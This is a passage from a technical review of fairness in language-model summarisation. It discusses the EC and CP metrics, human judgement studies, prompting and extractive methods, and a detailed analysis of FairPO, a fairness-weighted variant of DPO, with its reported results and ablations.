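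Gemma 2 27B had the best overall EC and Llama 2 70B the best overall CP, although Li and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet the fairest model in their abstract. Larger models were usually fairer than smaller ones in the same family, but GPT-4 had a worse overall CP than GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all thirteen, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues did not measure the summaries' fluency, relevance or factuality, so the results cannot show whether the fairer models wrote better or worse summaries.

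### How readers judge fairness

EC and proportional representation often give different results for the same summary. Li and colleagues checked four models on Amazon reviews and found correlations between the two measures of −0.07 to 0.02. To find out which measure was closer to human judgement, they picked 25 GPT-3.5 summaries on which the two differed. For each summary, three crowdworkers worked out the proportions of distinct positive and distinct negative opinions it mentioned, then rated it as fair or as leaning one way. The ratings were closer to EC in 17 cases and to proportional representation in 8.

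This is modest support for EC. The crowdworkers agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues found the 17-to-8 split statistically significant using bootstrap resampling, but a simple two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The instructions also favoured EC by defining a fair summary as one that mentions equal proportions of each side's opinions, whereas proportional representation would give the larger group more space. The result therefore supports EC as a measure of fairness under that definition, which readers might not have chosen themselves.

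Li and colleagues tested CP by drawing 5,000 bootstrap samples from the same annotations. In 95% of the samples, CP matched the annotators' judgement of which sentiment was over-represented, while an older corpus-level measure did so in 5%. The samples all reuse the same 25 summaries, so they add little independent evidence.

In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2020) let readers apply their own idea of fairness. They took 50 tweets about the 2016 US election and 50 about the MeToo movement, and built several 15-tweet summaries of each set. Some election summaries contained only pro-Democratic or only pro-Republican tweets, apart from a few neutral ones, and others were evenly balanced. The MeToo summaries varied in the same way between tweets by women and tweets by men. Six annotators, who were not told who had written the tweets, rated the fairness of each summary and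 gave their reasons.

The ratings closely followed the balance between the parties for the election, but did not correlate with the balance between men and women for MeToo. The annotators could apparently infer a writer's politics from a tweet but not the writer's gender, and they judged the MeToo summaries mainly on how well different opinions were represented. The social attributes in the FairPO study are sentiment, ideology and stance, which readers can usually recognise in the text, so they would probably notice the balance between those groups. A group that readers cannot recognise may still deserve fair coverage, but reader ratings would be a poor test of it.

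Shandilya and colleagues also checked whether ROUGE-1, a standard quality score, detects unfairness. They used it to compare each summary with ones that people had made from the same tweets. The correlation between this score and the share of annotators who called a summary very fair was only 0.51 to 0.64. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about the same as one with six of each. An unchanged ROUGE score after tuning would therefore be weak evidence that fairness had stayed the same.

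A measure based on opinions did better. Annotators scored how fully each summary represented each distinct opinion in the tweets, and Shandilya and colleagues calculated how uneven those scores were using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. This unevenness correlated at 0.74 to 0.94 with the share of annotators who found a summary very unfair. But the same six people made both sets of judgements, and each correlation is based on only six to eight summaries.

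### Fairness and quality in news summaries

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues measured quality as well as fairness. Their dataset, FairNews, contains 742 articles about 181 events. Each event has at least one article from a left-leaning publisher, one from a centrist publisher and one from a right-leaning publisher. They tested thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

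They used five fairness metrics:

- *Neutralisation* is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- *Equal fairness* is the gap between the political leaning with the most sentences and the one with the fewest.
- *Ratio fairness* is the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the sources.
- *Entity coverage* is the share of the named people, organisations and places in the sources that the summary retains.
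- *Entity sentiment similarity* compares the sentiment towards the two most frequently mentioned entities in the summary and in the sources.

FairNews has no human-written summaries, so the quality metrics compare each summary with the source articles. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and AlignScore estimates factual consistency. The table gives some results for the medium-sized and largest models in each family. Lower values are better in the first two score columns, and higher values are better in the last two.

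| Model | Equal fairness | Ratio fairness | Entity coverage | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 | 10.3% | 0.450 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.578 | 0.517 | 9.1% | 0.436 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.590 | 0.413 | 8.2% | 0.414 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 | 6.7% | 0.455 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.470 | 9.3% | 0.473 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 | 8.0% | 0.429 |

Medium-sized models often did best on fairness. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B each led its family on four of the five metrics, while Qwen 2.5 7B had more mixed results. No family led on every metric.

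Some of the fairness metrics conflict. Of the thirteen models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B had the smallest gaps between political leanings, but they also departed furthest from the political mix of the sources. Some conflict is unavoidable when one leaning has more articles than another. But 75 of the 181 events had exactly one article from each leaning, so the two goals were the same for those events. The metrics may also disagree partly because equal fairness classifies text one sentence at a time, while ratio fairness classifies the whole summary at once.

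Given a balanced set of articles, ten of the thirteen models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text. Li and colleagues found a skew in the same direction for news. Centrist text made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries instead of the expected third. In the coverage study, by contrast, three models favoured centrist news articles most, so whether models favour centrist content seems to depend on the measure.

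Fairness and factuality did not conflict in the Gemma family, where the 12B model had the highest AlignScore and led on most of the fairness metrics. They did conflict in the Llama family, where the 70B model had a higher AlignScore than the 8B model but was worse on all five fairness metrics. Because the models differ in size, training and summary length, we can't tell from either comparison how a model's factuality would change as tuning made it fairer.

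### Asking for balance in the prompt

Prompting is the easiest way to try to make a summary fairer. Li and colleagues tested a prompt that gave each document's social attribute and asked for a fair summary. They reported only whether EC or proportional representation changed more, which does not show that the summaries became fairer.

Huang and colleagues tested four prompts on FairNews. One was an instruction to avoid political bias, and another gave the model the persona of an unbiased assistant. The structured prompt listed guidelines for representing several viewpoints. The reference prompt called for faithful, proportional treatment and named each article's publisher and political leaning.

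The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvements on the medium-sized models. The other prompts improved some fairness metrics and worsened others, depending on the model. No prompt had much effect on the sentiment towards people and organisations. Entity coverage fell below its original level in all three families, which suggests that the summaries may have become less relevant, since a summary that names fewer of those involved may omit part of the story. However, the paper's appendix describes these effects as small.

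The appendix also compares fairness with ROUGE-1. The reference prompt produced the largest gains in neutral tone and the largest loss in ROUGE-1, which fell from 0.375 to 0.337 for Llama 3 8B. The other three prompts reduced that model's score by 0.007 to 0.014. These losses may not reflect a trade-off between fairness and quality, because ROUGE here measures overlap with the source articles, and replacing a loaded word with a neutral one can lower the score without making the summary worse. The reference prompt also specifies a concise summary, whereas the original prompt specifies a comprehensive one, and a shorter summary can repeat fewer of the sources' words.

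The reported losses are also suspiciously uniform. Under the reference prompt, ROUGE-1 falls by 0.037 or 0.038 for almost every combination of Llama or Qwen model and article order, although the models range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each of the other prompts has its own nearly constant loss. The models chose their words by random sampling, which would normally produce more variation, and the paper does not explain the pattern. Unless a repeat experiment confirms these figures, they are poor evidence of the size of any trade-off. Huang and colleagues do not report AlignScore for these prompts, so their effect on factuality is unknown.

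In another experiment, the largest model in each family acted as a judge, comparing summaries by all the models in that family and picking the fairest. For Gemma, this improved ratio fairness but worsened most of the other metrics. For Llama, it improved equal fairness and left the rest about the same, and for Qwen it changed little. Developers could use a judge like this to mark the fairer summary in each preference pair, but these results suggest its choices would often be unreliable. Plain DPO avoids this problem by ranking summaries with EC.

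In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. The idea comes from psychological research in which people reasoned more accurately about frequencies, such as 4 out of 8, than about abstract probabilities. They tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were balanced, and the rest had a 75–25 split in one direction or the other.

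The counting prompt did little on its own but worked better when combined with an instruction to think step by step. Compared with that instruction alone, the combination reduced a measure of how far summaries under-represent groups for all five models on tweets and for four of the five on reviews. Even the largest reductions were small, from 8.87 to 8.36 on tweets (Llama 3 70B) and from 7.82 to 7.44 on reviews (GPT-4o-mini). The exception on reviews was Llama 3 8B, which in one published example did not count as instructed. Prompts that supplied the true counts gave the fairest summaries, which suggests that models' difficulty in estimating the proportions contributes to the unfairness.

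Even so, the prompts rarely turned an unfair summary of tweets into a fair one. Under most prompts, almost exactly two-thirds of the tweet summaries counted as unfair. Two-thirds of the tweet sets were skewed, so this is the share one would expect if skewed sets always led to unfair summaries and balanced sets never did.

In the detailed results, GPT-3.5's summaries with the basic prompt differed from the proportions in the sources by 0.55 when most reviews were negative, but by only 0.15 when most were positive. This suggests that the summaries leaned towards praise. Li and colleagues found that summaries of Amazon reviews favoured negative ones, but they measured coverage, whereas these figures compare the share of sentences with each sentiment. A developer who tuned a model to correct one of these biases could make the other worse.

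Huang and colleagues did not measure quality in the REFER experiments, but one of their examples illustrates a possible trade-off. Llama 3 70B began a summary with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." Shoppers can see from this how common each view is, information that the Amazon sellers felt was missing. But the sentence takes up a fifth of a fifty-word summary without describing the product. No single review implies it, so it could also lower EC in the same way as padding.

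These prompting results are a poor guide to the effects of preference tuning. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its side effects are limited to that request, while tuning can change how a model writes even when the prompt doesn't mention fairness. Tuning might also teach a small model to balance opinions when it can't reliably follow an instruction to do so. A useful comparison would apply both methods to the same model and sources. The FairPO study includes a prompting baseline alongside its tuned models.

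### Selecting the content separately

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues developed two extractive methods to make summaries fairer by controlling what goes into them. FairExtract chooses tweets by clustering them, and FairGPT prompts GPT-3.5 to choose them under fairness constraints. They tested both methods on DivSumm, a collection of tweets in White-aligned, Hispanic and African-American dialects, using a fairness score and automatic quality metrics that included SUPERT, BLANC and UniEval.

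Both methods were fairer than the systems they were compared with. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues describe the quality of the summaries as competitive, which is a looser standard than showing that any loss stayed within a margin fixed in advance. Like Li and colleagues' extractive summaries, these summaries consist of copied sentences, so they provide no evidence about the fluency of generated ones. Copying also preserves each writer's dialect, which a language model might replace with standard English even if it covered every group's opinions equally.

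Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, decide a summary's content before a language model writes it. Their system extracts each film critic's verdicts on aspects such as plot, script and pacing, and merges them by looking for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a whole. A language model then turns each merged verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

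Aghaebe and colleagues tested a system that merges critics' verdicts before writing a summary. They used reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics explicitly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films. Some strong models, including GPT-5 and Qwen 14B, represented the disagreements reasonably well when writing directly from the reviews, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. When the verdicts were merged first, weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones, and the researchers report that the summaries remained fluent and grounded in the reviews. This suggests that some untuned models could represent disagreement better without writing less fluently.

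How well this protects minority opinions depends on the merging formula. Suppose six critics praise a film's pacing and two criticise it. If the formula minimises total disagreement, the merged verdict is positive, because a positive verdict conflicts with two critics and a negative one with six. The criticism then disappears from the summary. If the formula instead minimises the largest disagreement with any one critic, the two verdicts tie. The system averages tied verdicts, so the summary would describe opinion on the pacing as mixed.

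## How FairPO changes direct preference optimisation

FairPO changes two parts of plain DPO. To lower EC, it generates candidate summaries from the source set with some documents removed. To lower CP, it weights the chosen and rejected summaries separately, based on whether each would make the model's output more or less balanced across the corpus.

### Making the pairs

For each document set, Li and colleagues follow these steps:

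1. The untuned model summarises the full set in about 50 words.
2. FairPO averages the coverage differences within each group to find the most over-represented and the most under-represented group.
3. It removes randomly selected documents from the over-represented group, amounting to 10% of the set, and the model summarises the rest.
4. It puts those documents back, removes 10% from the under-represented group, and the model writes a third summary.
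5. The summary with the lowest EC becomes the chosen one and the summary with the highest EC becomes the rejected one. FairPO discards the third.

The three random samples that plain DPO compares may all be about equally balanced, in which case their EC values differ mostly by chance. FairPO pushes the summaries in opposite directions by removing favourable reviews from the input for one and critical reviews from the input for another. The first should then cover less of what satisfied customers liked, and the second less of the faults. The final selection is based on EC, so any of the three summaries can be chosen.

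In the earlier kettle example, suppose the model's first summary has three positive facts and one fault, which gives an EC of 0.1875. With one of the six favourable reviews removed, the model reports two positive facts and two faults, and EC is 0.021. With one of the two critical reviews removed instead, it reports four positive facts, and EC is 0.375. The second summary has the lowest EC and becomes the chosen one, while the third has the highest and becomes the rejected one. But the chosen summary captures 15 mentions and the rejected one 18, so this pair would train the model to prefer the less relevant summary, using mentions as a rough measure of relevance.

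Training treats the chosen and rejected texts as summaries of the full document set, even if the model didn't see one of the documents when writing. A statement that is accurate for seven reviews is usually still supported when an eighth is added. But the missing review may contradict statements about how common an opinion is, such as "all reviewers liked the handle". The chosen summary may also lack a useful point that only the missing document made.

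To avoid eliminating a small group altogether, FairPO considers removing documents only from groups that make up more than 10% of the set. This threshold works for the tweet datasets. FairPO removes two tweets from a set of 20 in MITweet, where a qualifying group has at least three. It removes three from a set of 30 in SemEval, where a qualifying group has at least four. If only one group is large enough, FairPO removes two different random subsets of that group.

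The rule may fail on Amazon reviews, where each set has eight reviews, so 10% is 0.8 of a review. Li and colleagues do not explain how they round this. If they round up, a group with a single review qualifies because it makes up 12.5% of the set, and removing that review eliminates the group. If they round down, FairPO removes nothing, and the extra summaries are ordinary random samples, as in plain DPO.

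### Tracking which groups the model favours

A model trained only on EC could still favour the same group slightly in every summary, so FairPO keeps running estimates of how the model treats each group. It starts by adding up the coverage differences of the documents in group $k$:

$$C_k(D,S) = \sum_{d_i \text{ in group } k} c(d_i, S)$$

The sum is positive if the summary over-represents the group and negative if it under-represents the group. Since the differences of all documents add up to zero, a summary that over-represents one group always under-represents another.

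The over-representation estimate $O(k)$ is a weighted average of these sums over the recent summaries that favoured the group:

$$O(k) = \frac{\sum |C_k(D,S)|\;\pi_\theta(S \mid D)/|S|}{\sum \pi_\theta(S \mid D)/|S|}$$

FairPO estimates a group's under-representation, $U(k)$, by applying the formula for over-representation, $O(k)$, to the recent summaries that disfavoured the group. Both estimates include chosen and rejected summaries. If $U(k)$ is larger than $O(k)$, FairPO treats the group as systematically under-represented.

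After each training step, FairPO reduces the influence of all earlier summaries by multiplying it by a discount factor, which is 0.75 for Llama 3.1 and 0.5 for Mistral and Gemma 2. After four more steps, a summary retains 32% of its influence for Llama and 6% for the other two models. Each step uses 16 pairs, or 32 summaries, so the estimates draw on the equivalent of about 128 recent summaries for Llama and 64 for the others. Discounting older summaries lets the estimates follow the model as it changes, but it also makes them noisy.

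The estimates measure how large the imbalances are but not how often they occur. Suppose nine recent summaries each favour a group by 0.1, one disfavours it by 0.4, and the model assigns all ten the same probability. The total is +0.5, so the group is over-represented overall, and CP would count it as such. But $O(k)$ is 0.1 and $U(k)$ is 0.4, so FairPO would treat the group as under-represented and increase its advantage.

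Weighting by $\pi_\theta(S \mid D)$ gives more influence to summaries that the current model is likely to write. A text's probability shrinks exponentially with its length. If each token has an average probability of 0.7, a 60-token summary is about 35 times as probable as a 70-token one, and dividing by $|S|$ does not correct this. If the code follows the published formula, a few short and predictable summaries could dominate both estimates.

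### Weighting the two summaries

FairPO converts the estimates into a weight for each group. For a chosen and a rejected summary, these are

$$w_{c,k} = \frac{2}{1 + \left(O(k)/U(k)\right)^{C_k(D,S_c)/\tau}}, \qquad w_{r,k} = \frac{2}{1 + \left(U(k)/O(k)\right)^{C_k(D,S_r)/\tau}}$$

The final weights $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the averages over all groups. Every weight lies between 0 and 2 and equals 1 when the group is in balance or the summary treats the group neutrally.

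Suppose a group has $O = 0.2$ and $U = 0.4$, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. The model tends to under-represent this group, so FairPO should encourage summaries that favour it.

| Normalised coverage difference for the group | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (summary favours the group) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (summary disfavours the group) | 0.67 | 1.33 |

With a ratio $O/U$ of 0.5, a chosen summary with a difference of +1 has a weight of 2/(1 + 0.5), or 1.33. If the difference is −1, the ratio is raised to the power −1, which gives 2, so the weight is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. The formula for rejected summaries inverts the ratio, so the weight is 0.67 for a difference of +1 and 1.33 for a difference of −1.

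The exponent uses normalised differences because the raw sums are often too small to change the weight much. A raw sum of 0.1 would give a weight of only 1.03 in this example. Li and colleagues normalise positive and negative sums separately across the training data.

A higher temperature brings the weights closer to 1. With $\tau = 2$, the example weights become 1.17 and 0.83, and with $\tau = 3$ they become 1.12 and 0.88. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for all models on MITweet. They used 2 for Mistral and 1 for the other models on Amazon reviews, and 3 for Mistral and 2 for the others on SemEval.

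Averaging the weights over groups can reduce their effect. If positive reviews are over-represented to the same degree that negative ones are under-represented, a chosen summary that corrects both gets a weight of 1.33 for each group. Amazon reviews also have a neutral group, and if that group is in balance, its weight of 1 lowers the average to 1.22.

*OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one of the baselines in the FairPO study, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a single weight that rises with the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected texts. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the weight depends on the gap in EC, which neither plain DPO nor FairPO's weights measure directly. Because OPTune's weight strengthens or weakens the whole update, it cannot adjust the effects of the chosen and rejected texts separately.

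### The objective and its gradient

FairPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairPO}} = \sigma(-m)\,\beta\left(w_r \log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_r \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S_r \mid D)} - w_c \log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_c \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S_c \mid D)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the ordinary DPO reward margin, without the new weights. FairPO treats $\sigma(-m)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradients of the two methods then differ only in the weights:

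$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_c \mid D) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_r \mid D)\right]$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[w_c\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_c \mid D) - w_r\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_r \mid D)\right]$$

The first term in each bracket raises the probability of the chosen summary, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. If both weights are 1, FairPO has the same gradient as direct preference optimisation.

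FairPO computes its scaling factor from the unweighted margin $m$. Putting $w_c$ and $w_r$ directly into the DPO loss would be simpler, but the scaling factor would then depend on a weighted margin, which Li and colleagues consider a poorer measure of how well the model separates the two summaries. Suppose training has doubled the probability of both summaries. The model separates them no better than before, so $m$ is 0 and the scaling factor is 0.5. With weights of 1.33 and 0.67 and $\beta = 1$, the weighted margin is 0.46 and the factor falls to 0.39, so the pair has less influence on training although the model has made no progress on it. Li and colleagues also tested the simpler version, and their overall fairness results were better with the unweighted margin.

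The scaling factor also affects fluency. When Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective without it on summaries of Reddit posts, the model just repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

### When both summaries lose probability

The DPO loss can fall even as the preferred text becomes less probable, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability moves to other texts that are just as good. But in experiments with one-token answers, when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the tokens whose probability rose the most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred answer.

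Similar texts are prone to this problem because lowering the probability of one also tends to lower that of the other. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama 3 8B model on a general preference dataset and found that the gradients of the two texts pointed partly in the same direction in 71.4% of pairs. The gradients probably overlap in FairPO's pairs too, since the same model writes both summaries from nearly the same documents.

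DPO-Shift reduces the problem by multiplying the rejected text's log ratio by a number slightly below 1. This raised the probability of the chosen texts compared with ordinary DPO, but it also reduced the reward margin somewhat. FairPO's weights can similarly favour the chosen summary, but they can also favour the rejected one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition that makes it possible to examine this. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, and let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For positive $\rho$, a small update on one pair lowers the probability of the rejected text without lowering that of the chosen one if

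$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{w_c}{w_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

Below this range both probabilities fall, and above it both rise. The ratio $w_c/w_r$ is always 1 in DPO but varies from pair to pair in FairPO.

The next table applies the condition to the weights from the earlier example, assuming gradients of equal size and a similarity of 0.6. The ratio must then lie between 0.6 and 1.67. The last two columns give the direction and relative size of the change in log probability.

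| Chosen summary | Rejected summary | $w_c$ | $w_r$ | Change for chosen | Change for rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (plain DPO) | Any (plain DPO) | 1 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Favours the neglected group | Disfavours it | 1.33 | 1.33 | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| Disfavours the neglected group | Favours it | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Favours the neglected group | Favours it | 1.33 | 0.67 | +0.93 | +0.13 |
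| Disfavours the neglected group | Disfavours it | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.13 | −0.93 |

FairPO behaves like DPO with a stronger or weaker update when the two summaries are biased in opposite directions. When they are biased in the same direction, their weights diverge and the update can leave the safe range. If both disfavour the neglected group, FairPO makes both less probable, including the fairer one. This could happen often if the model has a consistent bias, because it writes both summaries.

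Some of this effect is intended, since neither summary treats the neglected group well. But the objective does not specify which texts should become more probable instead, so they might be balanced summaries or vague or poorly written ones. The scaling factor can't be used to detect this problem, because the margin grows by 0.80 in the last row, just as in plain DPO.

The damage from poorly balanced updates seems to depend heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues developed a correction that rescales the two halves of each update to keep their ratio near the middle of the range. With ordinary DPO, it raised the average score on six general benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. None of these benchmarks measures summarisation. The correction uses averages over recent steps, so a developer could probably add it to FairPO without erasing the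 differences in weight between pairs. Li and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of their chosen and rejected summaries changed during training.

### What could protect summary quality

Unlike methods that include quality in the reward, FairPO has no term that rewards fluency, relevance or factuality. Any protection for summary quality therefore has to come indirectly from the training data, the reference model or the small scale of the tuning.

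The model itself writes both summaries in every pair, so it does not have to imitate an unfamiliar style. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls such data *on-policy* and describes generating it in a batch before training, as FairPO does, to avoid judging new texts throughout. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, provides some evidence that the source of the texts matters. The language model EuroLLM 9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own texts. When trained on another model's texts, it gained at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, although it did not suffer severe forgetting.

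Using two summaries from one model also helps to keep their shared qualities out of the training signal. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a text's log probability depends linearly on its features. Each DPO update then follows the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected texts, so a pair of equally fluent summaries does not affect fluency.

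FairPO's unequal weights weaken this cancellation. If both summaries are unusually long and the rejected one has the larger weight, the update also discourages length. Such effects should be small and roughly average out as long as the summaries are typical of what the model writes. The model also can't learn from these pairs to avoid faults that all the candidates share, such as the same factual error.

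The reference model offers limited protection because it affects the gradient only through the scaling factor $\sigma(-m)$, which can weaken a pair's effect but never pulls the model back towards its starting point. If training cut the probabilities of both summaries to a tenth of their original values, the margin would still be 0 and the pair would keep its full influence. Li and colleagues do not report their value of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

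The light tuning may do the most to protect summary quality. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They set the rank, which determines the matrices' size, to 16. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA then trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. They also stored the models in 8-bit precision to save memory. They trained for two passes through 1,000 document sets, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00005. With one pair per document set, that is only about 125 updates. They chose these settings using validation data but do not state whether summary quality influenced the choice.

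Research on forgetting partly supports this approach. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but that the loss of earlier abilities remains a serious problem. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods in twelve settings, eight of them in mathematics or coding. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of the twelve. In one of the other three, which used a small-capacity version of Qwen, a high learning rate made LoRA forget the most. Neither study measured summary quality, and a model could keep its mathematical ability while its summaries became vaguer.

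## What FairPO did to measured and perceived fairness

Li and colleagues tested FairPO on three small language models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took 1,000 document sets for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing from each of the Amazon, MITweet and SemEval datasets, and asked the models for summaries of about 50 words. They averaged the results over three random splits of the data.

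The test data closely resemble the training data. For the tweet datasets, Li and colleagues divided the tweets on each topic in half, trained on one half and drew the validation and test sets from the other, so the test sets contained no new topics. They also trained and tested within one kind of text at a time and left fairness across several domains to future work. A model tuned on product reviews might not summarise political tweets more fairly than an untuned one.

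No other team appears to have repeated the training, on these models or newer ones. Huang and colleagues cite the FairPO study in their work on news summaries but tested only prompts and selection by a judge. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adapted EC and CP to AI search engines but did not tune any models. It found that answers to 11,000 queries over-represented Wikipedia and under-represented the social media posts they cited. The evidence on FairPO's fairness therefore comes from a single paper about models that are now well behind the best available.

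### Overall scores

The table gives EC and CP averaged over the three datasets and multiplied by 100. Lower values are fairer.

| Method | Llama EC | Llama CP | Mistral EC | Mistral CP | Gemma EC | Gemma CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
| Prompting | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| Plain DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
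| OPTune | 4.54 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0.65 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

FairPO has the best average on both measures for every model. Compared with the untuned models, it lowered EC by 12% for Llama, 19% for Gemma and 21% for Mistral. The reductions in CP were much larger, at 62%, 66% and 73%. (A policy-gradient baseline, which Li and colleagues could train only on Llama, hardly changed either score.)

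Much of the improvement in EC does not depend on FairPO's additions. Plain DPO achieved a little over two-thirds of FairPO's reduction in EC on each of the three models. OPTune, which gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in EC, nearly matched FairPO on Llama. On one of the three splits, its EC was slightly better than FairPO's (4.52 against 4.57).

FairPO's advantage in CP is clearer. On Llama, its CP was about 0.2 lower than OPTune's in every split. FairPO had the lowest average CP in all nine combinations of model and split, and the lowest average EC in eight. The splits reuse the same underlying data, so the nine results are not independent, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores. But such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one test set.

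On Amazon reviews, tuning Llama with FairPO lowered EC from 7.95 to 6.87. For a document set containing only positive and negative reviews, the gap in average coverage between them would have shrunk from 15.9 to 13.7 percentage points. In a summary with ten simple facts, the average review in the favoured group would support 1.4 more facts than the average review in the other group, down from 1.6 before tuning, and few shoppers would notice the difference.

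CP on the same reviews fell from 1.89 to 0.42. Llama's summaries largely stopped favouring one sentiment across products, but individual summaries were still nearly as uneven as before. The improvement therefore matters more to a shop that publishes thousands of summaries than to someone reading one of them. CP can also be low when summaries are biased against whichever sentiment is in the minority, as in the earlier two-set example. Li and colleagues do not break down their results by which group dominated the sources, so the tuned models may still favour majorities.

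### Reviews and tweets

The effects varied considerably between datasets. The next table shows the range across the three models and the coverage paper's scores for randomly chosen sentences, converted to the same scale.

| Dataset | Measure | Untuned | FairPO | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | EC | 7.95–8.36 | 6.18–6.87 | 6.2 |
| MITweet | EC | 4.16–4.50 | 3.70–4.24 | 2.8 |
| SemEval | EC | 2.81–2.98 | 2.10–2.50 | 1.3 |
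| Amazon | CP | 1.89–2.83 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.8 |
| MITweet | CP | 0.59–0.61 | 0.40–0.48 | 0.3 |
| SemEval | CP | 0.96–1.41 | 0.43–0.66 | 0.1 |

The overall scores are plain averages, so they mostly reflect the Amazon reviews, where the values are largest. Depending on the model, Amazon accounts for 59% to 74% of FairPO's overall reduction in EC and 62% to 76% of its reduction in CP.

After tuning, EC on Amazon reviews was close to the score for random sentences, but on tweets it was still much higher. The comparison is rough because the test samples differ and low coverage reduces the EC of random sentences. Li and colleagues reached an EC of 1.7 on Amazon by choosing sentences to minimise EC, so there is room for improvement.

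FairPO beat plain DPO on EC in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and on CP in seven. Three of the four exceptions were on MITweet, where plain DPO gave Mistral better scores on both measures and Gemma a better CP score.

The CP results on MITweet are too noisy to support strong conclusions about any of the methods. Untuned Llama's CP was 0.26 on one split and 0.87 on another, a larger gap than those between methods. On the first split, FairPO left Llama's CP at 0.26 and raised Gemma's from 0.34 to 0.47. Small CP values are hard to compare because CP can't fall below zero, so chance imbalances push even a perfectly fair system slightly above it. The choice of entailment model also changes the CP rankings more on MITweet than on the other datasets.

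Prompting did surprisingly well on tweets. In this baseline, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt describes how the social attribute is distributed among the sources. It beat FairPO on SemEval with both models, giving Llama a CP of 0.29 compared with FairPO's 0.66. Its overall CP was also better than plain DPO's for both models. However, prompting reduced summary quality, and it needs the relevant labels every time the model writes a summary, whereas FairPO needs them only during training.

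### What each addition contributed

Li and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of FairPO at a time, to find out which parts mattered. One version kept FairPO's weights but chose its pairs from three random samples, as plain DPO does. Another kept the pairs made by removing documents but trained on them with the ordinary DPO objective. FairPO's scores in these ablations are identical to those for the first data split, so they evidently cover only that split. Adding plain DPO's scores from the same split gives all four combinations of pairs and objective.

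| Pairs and objective | Llama EC | Llama CP | Mistral EC | Mistral CP | Gemma EC | Gemma CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples, DPO objective (plain DPO) | 4.49 | 0.75 | 4.33 | 0.82 | 4.44 | 0.68 |
| Documents removed, DPO objective | 4.42 | 0.64 | 4.37 | 0.76 | 4.34 | 0.74 |
| Random samples, FairPO weights | 4.54 | 0.54 | 4.47 | 0.71 | 4.26 | 0.31 |
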